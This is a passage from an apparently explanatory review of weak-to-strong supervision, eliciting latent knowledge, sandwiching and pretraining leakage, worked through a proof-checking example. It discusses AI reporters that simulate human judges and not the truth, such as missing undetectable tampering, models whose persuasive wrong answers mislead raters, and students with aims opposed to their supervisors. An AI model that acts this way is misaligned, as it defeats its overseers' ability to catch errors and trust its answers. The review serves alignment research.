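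People can only train the reporter on situations they understand, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts what the system has worked out into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer. If the people never make a mistake, both reporters answer every training question correctly. They differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, which is when the developers need the reporter most.

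If people mislabel some of the training data, the human simulator matches their mistaken labels and the direct translator doesn't, so training favours the simulator. In the running example, a direct translator's answer would depend on whether the model has found an error in the proof, while a human simulator's would depend on whether a specialist would find one.

Christiano and colleagues don't claim that training will produce the simulator, and they find it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way for a model to answer. But they are looking for training methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one believable way it could fail.

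Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the argument into theorems. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the system's own beliefs, and they call a system robustly capable if it does as well as possible at its training objective, even when conditions change. They prove two results:

- If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system gives the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones.
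- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that simulates the evaluator, provided that the training method is indifferent between robustly capable systems.

The first result requires a system that optimises its objective perfectly, and a student trained briefly on a few thousand labels is far from that. The second shows only what may happen, and its indifference condition is doubtful in practice because training a pretrained model surely favours some solutions over others. Nobody knows whether it favours honest ones. Both results also concern training that depends only on the system's behaviour, so they don't cover methods that use its internal activations.

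EleutherAI describes the same tension in Bayesian terms. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. We can work out a simple version. Suppose the student considers two explanations of some yes-or-no labels. Either they are the truth with random errors at rate *e*, or they are the supervisor's verdicts, which the student can reproduce exactly. If the second explanation is correct, each label raises the log odds in its favour by an average of

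*H*(*e*) = −*e* ln *e* − (1 − *e*) ln(1 − *e*)

If the student starts with odds of a million to one for the truth, it needs 13.8 nats of evidence to reach even odds. A supervisor who is wrong 40% of the time provides 0.67 nats per label, so the student needs about 21 labels. A supervisor who is wrong 5% of the time provides 0.20, so it needs about 70. If the supervisor makes no errors, the odds never move and the student keeps its starting preference.

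These numbers shouldn't be taken literally, because real training doesn't follow Bayes' rule and a student has far more than two options. But they illustrate why reducing the number of errors may help less than one would hope if the student can predict the remaining ones.

### Measuring how much the student copies

Researchers can measure copying directly by comparing the student's and the supervisor's answers on the test set. The table shows a hypothetical comparison for 100 proofs in the running example, where the supervisor scores 60% and the student 75%.

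| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 57 | 3 |
| Supervisor wrong | 18 | 22 |

The supervisor and student agree on 79 proofs, the 57 that both judge correctly and the 22 that both get wrong. On a yes-or-no task, agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy exactly when the two share more mistakes (22) than the student makes alone (3). It is higher than the student's accuracy exactly when they share more mistakes than the student corrects (18).

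Burns and colleagues found that with plain fine-tuning, agreement between student and supervisor was consistently high and often well above the supervisor's accuracy. This held for language tasks, chess and reward modelling, and for models of all sizes. The confidence loss reduced agreement. In a handful of its most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which means the student corrected more of the supervisor's mistakes than it repeated.

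The student and supervisor may make the same mistake because some proofs are hard for everyone, even if the student didn't copy the error. The ceiling model never sees the supervisor's labels, so its mistakes help estimate the effect of difficulty. If it also misjudges eight of the 40 proofs the supervisor got wrong, difficulty could account for about eight of the 22 mistakes the student shares with the supervisor. The other 14 probably come from the labels.

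Copying also shows up during training. When supervisors were much weaker than their students, the decline described earlier began before the students had gone through the data once, so it can't come from memorising examples over repeated passes. The student must be learning the supervisor's general habits. Stopping when accuracy against the answer key was highest gave about 15 points more PGR than training to the end on the language tasks, and about five points more on reward modelling. When supervisor and student were close in size, accuracy usually rose throughout training.

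Surprisingly, larger students agreed with the supervisor less than smaller ones did, especially on examples where the supervisor was wrong. This happened even though Burns and colleagues trained the students to match the supervisor's labels, without early stopping, and the larger students had more capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model may have trouble fitting the errors of a smaller one, at least with limited data, and note similar findings in research on distillation.

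This helps weak-to-strong training, but it may not hold for human supervisors. A large model has probably been trained on many proofs containing human mistakes, along with comments from readers who missed them. A larger model could well be better at predicting such mistakes, which would reverse the trend with model size.

### Labels with the same accuracy and different mistakes

Burns and colleagues separated the number of mistakes from their kind by building sets of labels that were all equally accurate. They started from the correct labels and flipped some until the accuracy matched a weak model's. In one set they flipped labels at random. In others they flipped the labels of the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions on which the ceiling model was least confident, or the questions it got right with the most confidence.

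PGR varied widely between these sets, and the course of training also differed. With real weak-model labels, students generalized for a while and then began to learn the errors. They learned the errors much faster when these fell on the longest questions, a pattern that is easy to learn. With random errors, students often kept improving, because they learned the signal in the labels but not the errors.

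Random errors are easy for a student to overcome. If each label is wrong with the same probability below one half, the correct answer is still the more likely label for every question, so a student with enough data will learn it. We can therefore learn little about human supervision from a stand-in that adds random noise to correct labels. Burns and colleagues make this point about their own random labels.

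Burns and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with science questions, training linear classifiers on a language model's internal activations. The weak supervisors used only some of the activations, while the student had access to all of them and so could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The supervisors ranged from about 58% to 85% accuracy, and students barely improved on them. When the supervisors' labels were replaced with labels containing random errors at the same rates, students were much more accurate than the labels they were trained on.

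They then mixed the two by adding random noise to the labels of a supervisor the student could reproduce. The student reached only about the accuracy the supervisor had before the noise was added, because it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones. A high PGR on noisy human labels could likewise mean only that the student has averaged out people's careless mistakes while still reproducing every misconception they share.

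In the last test in this series, Burns and colleagues made the weak labels trivial to copy by adding to every prompt a sentence in which someone gives the weak label as their opinion and asks for the student's. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. In the running example, where the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, the added sentence would lower the student's score from 66% to about 60% with plain fine-tuning, and from 84% to about 61% with the confidence loss.

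The student's knowledge and the accuracy of the labels were the same as before, so the drop must come from the ease of copying. The test is extreme because no real prompt contains the supervisor's verdict. A model supervised by people would have to predict that verdict itself, and how accurately it could do so is unknown. The confidence loss still helped somewhat on several tasks, but its average of 0.046 has an uncertainty of 0.108.

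Researchers could test cases between these extremes by including the supervisor's opinion in only a fraction of the prompts, or by replacing it with a hint that matches the supervisor's verdict 80% of the time. If PGR drops sharply with even a weak hint, then a modest ability to predict people's judgments would be enough to make human supervision much less effective.

### Which mistakes each setup contains

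Weak-to-strong experiments train the student on real mistakes, but those mistakes come from a small model. Burns and colleagues suggest checking these experiments against human supervision, for example by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models. In the running example, people with modest training would judge 2,000 proofs, and the researchers would choose a small model that is equally accurate on the same proofs. They would then train one copy of the student on the people's labels, one on the small model's labels, and one on labels with the same number of random errors.

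Suppose PGR is 0.8 with random errors, 0.5 with the small model and 0.2 with people. The small model would then be a poor substitute for human supervisors, and published results that rely on small models would be too optimistic for this task. If people and the small model both gave about 0.5, researchers could keep using the cheaper labels with more confidence. At ten minutes per proof, the human labels would take about 330 hours, which is expensive compared with the usual weak-to-strong experiment but affordable for a large laboratory.

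In sandwiching, people make the mistakes, but the student model often isn't trained on them. Bowman and colleagues, for example, kept their model fixed, so their experiment shows how often people are wrong when they work with a model, but not whether a model would learn those mistakes in training. Researchers can test this by using the participants' final verdicts as training labels.

Non-experts may also err differently from experts who are working at the limit of their abilities. Someone with modest training may accept a proof because they don't notice that it misuses a theorem. A specialist would notice, but might skim a step that looks routine. The specialist's mistakes are the ones that matter for superhuman systems, since developers will presumably hire the best judges they can find. Researchers could study these mistakes by giving specialists proofs from a neighbouring field, or proofs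 with errors that only a larger panel has found, and comparing their mistakes with those of the non-experts.

Sandwiching, unlike weak-to-strong experiments, includes mistakes that the student causes. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor labels the data before the student's training begins, so the student can't influence the labels. In sandwiching, a person talks to the model and may give wrong labels because its wrong answers are persuasive, as in the RLHF experiment by Wen and colleagues described at the start. A sandwiching result with an unpersuasive model may therefore not hold for a persuasive one. These mistakes should also be easy for the student to predict, because its own arguments caused them.

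### Do people know which items they can label?

Easy-to-hard experiments train only on correct labels, so the model has no supervisor mistakes to copy. In practice, people would have to choose the easy items without an answer key, so the approach assumes they know which items they can label correctly. The usual experiments don't test this assumption, because they start from labels the researchers know are correct.

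Bowman and colleagues' participants were overconfident, which gives some reason to doubt that people can tell which questions they will get right. They were answering specialist questions, so people may know their limits better on simpler material. But people wrongly believe an item is easy when a wrong answer looks right, and a student may be able to learn that pattern.

A test of the assumption could go as follows.

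1. Show people 2,000 proofs of mixed difficulty and ask them to label only those they are sure about.
2. Compare these labels with the answer key. Suppose people label 500 proofs and get 30 of them wrong.
3. Train one copy of the student on the 500 labels as people gave them, and another on the same proofs with the 30 mistakes corrected.
4. Train a third copy with 30 mistakes placed at random.
5. Compare all three on hard proofs.

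The difference in performance between the first two copies measures how much harm people's overconfidence does. If the third copy does about as well as the second, random mistakes at this rate do little harm, and any loss in the first copy comes from the pattern of people's mistakes. The proofs that people choose may also be less varied than a set chosen by school grade. To measure the effect of this separately, the researchers could train another copy on 500 correctly labelled proofs chosen by grade.

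Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from an engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the data can't determine whether the model has learned to predict correctness or the engineer's verdict. The two predictions differ on code with failures too subtle for the engineer to spot, so a standard easy-to-hard test can distinguish them only if its hard set includes items that would fool the labellers. A test set of advanced proofs whose errors are obvious to any specialist would not distinguish them. Researchers can have the labellers judge a sample of the hard items as well, then score the student separately on the items the labellers get wrong.

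### When another feature stands out more than truth

A student may also generalize from correct easy labels to something that has nothing to do with the supervisor. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using datasets in which some other feature competes with the truth. They compared an easy-to-hard method with several methods that use no labels, some based on prompts and others on probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations). They trained the easy-to-hard probe on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger.

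One task was to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school maths problem. The researchers picked one solution at random and had the prompt indicate that a character agreed with it. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Although all three cues were equally irrelevant, Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement lowered accuracy more because it is more salient to the model.

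When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods did well when the prompt asked about political leaning, so the feature that already stood out affected the answers more than the prompt did. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness.

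Earlier theoretical work helps explain this for methods without labels. One such method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a feature that gives a statement and its negation opposite, confident scores, because truth should have this property. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can have it too. In the running example, "the reader will agree with this" flips when we negate a statement, just as "this is true" does. Their experiments suggest that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent.

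Conversely, Anthropic notes that its label-free method can't bring out a skill that isn't salient to the pretrained model. For example, it would do no better than chance at detecting someone's preference for poems about the sun. People therefore need to provide some supervision whenever they want something other than what is most salient to the model.

Canavan and colleagues used models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and didn't test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method, so their results don't show how a student fine-tuned on weak labels would behave. But their test would be easy to add to any of the three setups. Researchers could insert a line into each test proof saying that a famous mathematician has endorsed it or has doubts about it, and assign these lines at random. If the student accepts endorsed proofs more often than doubted ones, it has partly learned to defer to reputation.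 Human labels could make this worse, since people who can't follow a proof may rely on the reputation of whoever vouches for it.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In the original weak-to-strong procedure, the supervisor learns the task from the same kind of data it later labels. Real supervisors will sometimes have to judge material that is unfamiliar as well as difficult. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from a different machine.

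In one experiment, researchers trained a weak model on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur. On 11 of the 19, a strong student trained on those labels did worse than its supervisor, so PGR was negative. When the supervisor labelled ordinary photographs instead, PGR was positive. A positive PGR on familiar data therefore doesn't guarantee that the student will improve on its supervisor on other data. In the running example, researchers could run a similar test by training the supervisor on algebra and having it label geometry proofs.

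Jeon and colleagues found that weak models' accuracy varies much more on unfamiliar data, which makes it useful to have several supervisors and find out which ones to trust. Their method trains the student on a weighted combination of the supervisors' labels,

*θ*₁*w*₁(*x*) + *θ*₂*w*₂(*x*) + … + *θ*ₘ*w*ₘ(*x*)

where the weights *θ* add up to 1. The student first trains on the examples where all the supervisors agree. After that, the procedure alternates between updating the student and updating the weights, both to reduce the difference between the student's predictions and the combined label. The most accurate supervisor usually ended up with the highest weight, although the method never used the correct labels. On unfamiliar data, Jeon and colleagues report improvements over the best alternative of 55% for images, 57% for text classification and 33% for preferences between replies.

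If every supervisor gives the same wrong label, no choice of weights can correct it, and the student's first round of training will include it because the supervisors agree. Researchers can estimate how much two supervisors' mistakes overlap from how often the two agree. If each is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no task and they err independently, they will agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the proofs. If they actually agree on 76%, the correlation between their errors is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

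If the errors of *M* supervisors have correlation *ρ*, averaging over the supervisors leaves a fraction *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*M* of the variance that a single supervisor's errors would cause. Twenty supervisors with independent errors would leave 5% of it. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty would leave 52.5%, and adding more couldn't bring this below 50%. Jeon and colleagues tried different architectures and data sources, but many of their experiments used copies of one model that differ only in their random starting point, and such copies are likely to share many errors. People who learned mathematics from the same textbooks may also share many errors.

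The method's weighting could also cause problems with human supervisors, because it favours whoever's labels the student can predict most easily. For the models in these experiments, that was usually the most accurate supervisor, which fits the finding that large models have trouble learning small models' mistakes. But if a student is good at predicting people, the most predictable person could be someone with simple, consistent prejudices. Researchers could check for this by including one supervisor who follows a simple wrong rule, such as accepting all short proofs, and measuring how much weight that supervisor receives.

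### Better labels, better generalization, or both

Scalable oversight is meant to prevent a supervisor's mistakes by helping the supervisor, while weak-to-strong methods are meant to make the student generalize correctly despite them. Burns and colleagues describe the two as complementary, and each might make up for a weakness in the other.

Methods that help the student generalize depend on the predictions it already tends to make. Burns and colleagues hope to recognise good generalization without an answer key by checking whether the student can disagree with wrong labels, gives consistent answers, and needs to change little during training. A good simulation of a person could have at least the last two properties. Likewise, the confidence loss can't help much if the student's own answers are already predictions of the supervisor's verdict.

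One result suggests that a student retains knowledge even when its answers reflect its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train linear classifiers on a model's activations, and the classifiers averaged 72% accuracy across a group of language tasks. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the classifiers, accuracy rose to 78%. Fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82%. The weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations, and the classifiers were noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers. But the classifiers still needed correct labels, so this method can only help where people have some labels they can trust.

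Helping the supervisor with debate or critiques may reduce the number of mistakes, but those that remain are often cases where a model's arguments misled the judge, and they may be easier for the student to copy. Help can also lower PGR even when the student improves. Suppose it raises the accuracy of the labels from 60% to 73% and the student's accuracy from 75% to 76%. With a ceiling of 90%, PGR falls from 0.5 to 3/17, or about 0.18. When the supervisor changes, researchers should therefore compare the students' accuracy rather than rely on PGR.

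The simplest combined design trains the student on labels from an assisted supervisor. To find out whether the combination is worthwhile, researchers need to run the experiment four ways: with neither assistance nor a method that improves generalization, with each alone, and with both. Suppose the student scores 75% with neither, 79% with assistance alone, 80% with the confidence loss alone and 81% with both. Independent effects would add up to a gain of nine points, but the actual gain is six, which suggests that the two remedies correct many of the same mistakes. If the score with both were 86%, each would be making the other more effective.

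Another design would build on *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by sending the items whose labels it withholds to people with more time or better tools. This requires knowing which labels or predictions to trust, and confidence may not be a reliable guide. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions, which are right or wrong, with political value judgements, which have no correct answer. An ideal method would be confident about the maths and undecided about the politics. They measured what share of the variation in the scores came from the maths, where 50% means equal confidence about both. Every method that worked without correct labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some that were good at separating right solutions from wrong ones.

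Better supervision can also be used to check the result. EleutherAI argues that even if a model generalizes as intended, someone has to verify this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. A developer could train the student on many cheap labels and save the expensive, assisted verdicts for a small validation set. That set would also give the developer a better signal for early stopping.

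A validation set can be fairly small. Suppose two versions of the student from different points in training disagree on 10% of proofs, and one is five points more accurate than the other. With 300 reliable verdicts, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, which is small enough to tell the better version from the worse. The people who give these verdicts should not be the ones who labelled the training data, and should preferably have a different background. Otherwise they may make the same mistakes, and the check will favour the version that best copies those mistakes.

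## Checking whether the student had already seen human answers

A student may outscore its supervisor because its pretraining data included human answers to similar tasks, and the supervisor only has to prompt it to produce answers like those. This problem, called pretraining leakage, is broader than contamination, in which the test questions themselves appear in the training text. Deleting every test question would still leave plenty of human writing about the same kind of task.

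Burns and colleagues point out that a model might acquire superhuman abilities through reinforcement learning or other training that doesn't imitate people. They suspect such abilities are harder to elicit, which would make results on today's tasks too optimistic.

### One flaw in three forms

Weak-to-strong experiments mostly use well-known benchmarks. Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets, including SciQ, a set of simple science questions. They think it highly likely that GPT-4's training text includes similar questions in some form. A training method can also leak information about good answers. They gave the student an extra round of next-word training on chatbot replies, some of which may have come from people or stronger models, so the student could learn from these what a good reply looks like. Collecting replies only from weaker models would avoid this.

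Sandwiching depends on leakage by design. In Cotra's medical example, non-experts try to get the model to write like the doctors whose work it has read. If a model knew more medicine than any doctor, it would have read no doctors' writing at that level to imitate.

In easy-to-hard experiments, the hard problems usually have published solutions, so the easy examples may only prompt the model to recall what it has already read. Training on easy chess puzzles did not improve performance on hard ones. This may be because the hard puzzles had no published solutions, but there are other possible explanations.

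An average PGR can hide the effect of human answers the student has already seen. Suppose half the test proofs in the running example resemble published ones, and the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 30 points in each half. A PGR of 0.5 could then come from 0.8 on the familiar proofs and 0.2 on the others. The 0.2 is the better guide to how well supervision would work on tasks with no human answers to learn from.

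### Prompts and random labels

The easiest check is to prompt the student before fine-tuning it. Burns and colleagues did this on seven language tasks, both without examples and with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt. Most of their models did poorly. For the largest models, however, five examples worked about as well as fine-tuning on correct labels on many of the tasks, so the relevant knowledge was fairly easy to bring out.

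Burns and colleagues also tried prompts with five examples labelled by the weak supervisor. With these prompts, the largest students matched or beat students fine-tuned on weak labels in the ordinary way, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss was generally better still. They conjecture that leakage raises prompting scores more than fine-tuning scores. If so, comparisons on familiar benchmarks will overstate how well prompting would work for supervising future models.

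Examples in a prompt also show the model what format to use. Canavan and colleagues isolate this effect with a baseline that uses randomly labelled examples. Suppose the student in the running example scores 70% with no examples, 74% with randomly labelled ones and 75% after training on weak labels. The supervisor's judgments may then account for as little as one point of the five-point gain.

Random feedback is a useful control in training too. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that Qwen models improve on benchmarks even when developers reward them at random, and attributes this to leaked data. Llama models did not show this effect. The automated search for weak-to-strong methods described earlier used a Qwen student, while EleutherAI's student was a Llama model. The finding may not apply to every Qwen version or to fine-tuning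 on labels, but a control run with random labels would easily show whether it applies to a particular experiment.

### Elicitation without human labels

A low score from prompting doesn't rule out leakage, because a better method might still bring the knowledge out. Wen and colleagues developed such a method, internal coherence maximization, which has the model label a dataset so that each label is easy to predict from the others. In the running example, it would work roughly as follows.

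1. Give random verdicts to about eight proofs.
2. Pick another proof and give it the verdict that the model finds most likely in light of the verdicts so far.
3. Repair contradictions. A proof of a statement and a proof of its negation can't both be sound, for instance.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score below. If it doesn't, usually discard it, and be stricter about this as the search goes on.
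5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the proofs have verdicts, then fine-tune the model on them.

The score is

*U* = *α* · Σ log *P*(verdict *i* | all other verdicts) − (number of contradictions)

where *α* sets the balance between the two parts. The second part is there because a model can predict the verdicts perfectly if they are all the same.

With this method, Llama 3 models reached 77.0% at judging solutions to school maths problems and 90.9% at recognising common misconceptions. Training on correct labels gave 78.1% and 92.0%. When asked directly, the untuned models scored only 48% and 60%, so anyone using a simple prompt would have concluded that they knew very little about either task.

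This makes label-free elicitation a good baseline for weak-to-strong experiments. If the proof judge reached 80% with label-free elicitation but 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels, the labels would have held the student back, and a PGR of 0.5 would not show this.

Wen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that contamination explains their results. The untuned models scored close to chance, the researchers had changed the format of the questions, and the method also worked on data for training a production assistant, which was not in Claude Sonnet 4's pretraining text. These are decent arguments against memorised test questions but weak ones against leakage, which Burns and colleagues define to include slight reframings of a task. A model that has never seen a company's training data has still read a great deal about what makes advice helpful. *Self-Improvement as Coherence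 Optimization* (2026) likewise argues that such methods are unsupervised only in the elicitation step, and are semi-supervised when the whole training process is considered.

One task was too hard for the people who tried it. Five annotators read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to decide which was more likely to be the man's. They were right 60% of the time on 100 pairs. The model reached 79.7% without labels and 80.5% with correct ones. Wen and colleagues chose the task to study what pretrained models already know, not to improve such predictions. The result shows that a model can have a skill that people lack, and that researchers can elicit it without human labels. But the task doesn't rule out leakage, because text often comes with its author's name or mentions their gender. The model could have seen the right answers many times even though no person could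 have worked them out.

Human labels did help in a few cases. Wen and colleagues trained reward models based on Claude Sonnet 4 and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without human labels. On two difficult test sets, covering chat and mathematics, most of the models stayed near chance, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human-labelled comparisons reached 66%. Tasks like these, where label-free elicitation fails and correct labels help, are better for testing supervision than tasks where the model needs no help.

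Label-free elicitation can also fail for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. Canavan and colleagues note that earlier tests mostly used balanced datasets, and found that no method worked reliably when one answer was much more common than the other. In one of their tasks, 99% or all of the training examples were harmless computer commands. If only one proof in a hundred were flawed, a poor result might reflect the imbalance, so researchers should first try the baseline on a balanced sample.

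### A student that never saw a label

Another approach is to change the student. Burns and colleagues did this with image models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have sorted into categories. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network trained on human labels. The students were models pretrained with DINO, which learns from images without labels, so they had not been trained on human answers.

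AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs. The researchers froze each DINO model and trained a linear classifier on its internal activations to predict those labels, then tested it on another 10,000 photographs. They measured the ceiling by training the same kind of classifier on the correct labels. The table shows accuracy and PGR in per cent.

| DINO model | Supervisor (AlexNet) | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
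|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 57.8 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 41.5 |

The stronger model gained more points over its supervisor (7.6 versus 4.1) but recovered a smaller share of a much larger gap. If the errors in the three scores are independent, the two PGR figures have standard errors of about eight and three percentage points, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

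The test shows that a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen any answers in pretraining, so leakage can't fully explain weak-to-strong gains, at least for images. Burns and colleagues call the test a proof of concept, which seems right because it used only one supervisor and one dataset.

The knowledge involved is still human-level. People defined the categories, sorted the photographs, and can check whether a picture shows a teapot. The students' pretraining also reflected human choices. Lao (2026) argues in *Position* that unlabelled images still carry human supervision, because photographers decide what to centre in the frame and researchers decide which pictures to collect. Methods such as DINO rely on this when they treat different versions of a picture as showing the same thing. Lao notes that performance on ImageNet fell when developers added more generic pictures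 to the training data of DINO-type models.

This is a much weaker form of leakage than reading the answers, since the model can learn from a well-framed photograph that there is an object, but not what people call it. Still, it means we can't assume the result would hold for data that nobody had selected with human categories in mind.

### How much depends on pretraining

Even if a student doesn't need to see labels in pretraining, it may still need a lot of pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran weak-to-strong experiments on 154 saved versions of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, each from a different point in pretraining. Models of about one billion parameters supplied the labels. A linear classifier on the student's frozen activations predicted which of two replies people would find more helpful,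 or which was less harmful.

The earliest students, including roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia, did not beat their supervisors. Pythia's results then improved and eventually levelled off, with some fluctuation. The student's success was closely related to how well a linear classifier could read the relevant concept from the model's activations. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, this explained about 90% of the variation in the student's success. Part of that relationship is built into the design, because the student was itself a linear classifier and could use only the information in those activations.

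Yao and colleagues also offer a theory in which the correct answer depends on a single direction in a space with a large number of dimensions, *d*. A model starting in a random direction has a correlation of only about 1/√*d* with the right one, or 0.01 if *d* is 10,000. The amount of training data grows in proportion to *d*, and under the theory's assumptions, the model makes essentially no progress even with correct labels. If pretraining has brought it close enough to the right direction, its expected squared distance from that direction after *T* training steps is at most about

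*q*^*T* · *D*(start) + (1 − *q*^*T*) · *D*(limit)

where *q* is slightly less than 1 and *D*(limit) depends on the supervisor's bias and the noise in training. The student therefore approaches the right direction but stops short of it. In simulations, students that started with a correlation of 0.1 never beat their supervisors. Those that started at 0.7 or more did, although very long training made them worse again.

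These findings do not show that the students relied on leaked answers. An early version of Pythia was trained on less human text of every kind, so its training data contained fewer answers, but it is also worse at representing everything else. In the theory, pretraining uses no answers. It finds the direction along which the inputs vary most, which is enough for weak-to-strong gains if that direction is close to the right one. The image test also fits this explanation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge other theories in which weak-to-strong gains need no pretraining. Their experiments with language models covered only reward modelling.

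Researchers could separate leakage from general competence by pretraining two models on equal amounts of text. The first model's text would include discussions of errors in proofs, and the second's would have more ordinary mathematics instead. If PGR on the proof task were 0.5 for the first model, a PGR of 0.45 for the second would mean that leakage explains little of the result, while 0.1 would mean that it explains most of it. This requires two pretraining runs, so it is realistic only with fairly small models.

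### Problems newer than the training text

Writing new problems is much cheaper than pretraining a new model. The researchers pick a student whose training text ends on a known date, and test it on problems whose proofs mathematicians wrote after that date or had not published by then. First Proof's problems meet this condition for models trained before the problems were released.

Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling model score 60%, 75% and 90% on old proofs, and 58%, 66% and 82% on new ones. PGR falls from 0.5 to 0.33. The student may have remembered some of the old proofs, or the new ones may be harder. It would help to test an older student whose training text ends before either set was written, because a similar drop in its PGR couldn't come from having seen the old proofs.

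The test needs a lot of proofs. With 500 in each set, the standard error of the difference in PGR would be about 0.13, so the drop of 0.17 would be inconclusive. With 2,000 in each, the standard error would be about 0.07. There aren't that many research-level proofs, but newly written exercises or proofs with planted errors might work instead.

Testing on new problems rules out memorised answers, but most new proofs use techniques that people have already explained many times. A student that does well on new problems may still be relying on leakage in the broader sense. Researchers could ask specialists to rate how closely each proof follows published arguments, then report PGR separately for the least familiar proofs.

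### Skills gained without human examples

A model can learn things from reinforcement learning that nobody has written down. In a language model, however, it is hard to tell which skills are new. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that a pretrained model allowed enough attempts can solve at least as many problems as the same model after reinforcement learning. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

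1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256, so the student may have had the skill before this training made it reliable. Researchers can test this by running the student as it was before this training many times on each problem. If the task is checking proofs, they should ask it to locate the error, since repeated yes-or-no guesses will soon include the right answer.

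*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also finds that earlier training largely determines whether reinforcement learning works with scarce data, noisy rewards or rewards the model generates itself. Models that had failed under these conditions succeeded only if they were first fine-tuned on written-out reasoning, and further pretraining on reasoning-heavy text strengthened the effect. A skill that appears during reinforcement learning can therefore depend heavily on the text used in earlier training.

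AlphaZero is a cleaner case because it learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its internal activations for ideas missing from human play. They kept those that another AI system could learn and use, then showed examples to four top grandmasters. All four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. In one example, most players would continue an attack by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board.

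This shows that a system can contain useful knowledge that experts lack, and that researchers can find some of it. But here people were learning from the system, whereas supervision requires them to direct a system that has more knowledge than they have. No published weak-to-strong experiment appears to have used a superhuman game-playing system as the student.

Such an experiment seems feasible. The researchers would need a question whose answer AlphaZero doesn't already compute as part of playing, such as whether a certain knight will be lost within ten moves if both sides play well. Club players would label several thousand positions, and the researchers would train a classifier on AlphaZero's activations using those labels. Chess is one of the few subjects with an answer key above human level, because a strong chess program could compute one by searching deeply. The researchers could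 report PGR separately for positions that grandmasters also misjudge.

AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and Schut and colleagues found that both mattered for identifying its ideas. A classifier that uses only the network's activations for one position might therefore miss knowledge that emerges during the search. The ceiling model would miss it too, so a high PGR wouldn't show that the researchers had elicited everything AlphaZero can work out.

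### Will future models have read the answers too?

Developers will presumably keep pretraining models on human text, so an experiment that removes all leakage could be less realistic than one that leaves some in.

This argument is a good one when applied to concepts. People want to supervise properties such as honesty, harmlessness and correctness, and future models will have read a great deal about all of them, so a student doesn't need to discover for itself what a valid proof is. The argument is weaker for particular cases, since no text explains what is wrong with a proof that nobody can follow. Today's experiments often use students that have read about both the concept and cases like those in the test, whereas a superhuman model would have read only about the concept.

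Researchers could reproduce this by leaving general explanations of proof and corrections of simple mistakes in the pretraining text but removing discussions of errors in advanced proofs. The student would learn from this text what people mean by an error but would have to recognise difficult ones on its own. This setup is closer to the real problem than one with no human text, and a good result would be stronger evidence than one from an ordinary benchmark.

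Human text can also make supervision harder, because a model can learn from it which mistakes people tend to make. Removing that text makes it harder for the student to copy the supervisor's mistakes, but also harder for the supervisor to elicit the right answers. The DINO students had no labels to recall and no human mistakes to imitate, so their PGRs of 57.8% and 41.5% could underestimate or overestimate what human supervision would achieve.

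## Checking whether the result survives an uncooperative student or heavy optimisation

The students described so far had no evident reason to resist their supervisors, and researchers mostly tested reward models on material that nobody had optimised to score well. A superhuman student could have aims that conflict with its supervisor's. A reward model learned from weak supervision could also become inaccurate once developers train another model hard to score well on it. Even a proof judge with no aims can fail in this way if a proof-writing model learns which errors the judge overlooks.

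### The assumption that base models don't deceive

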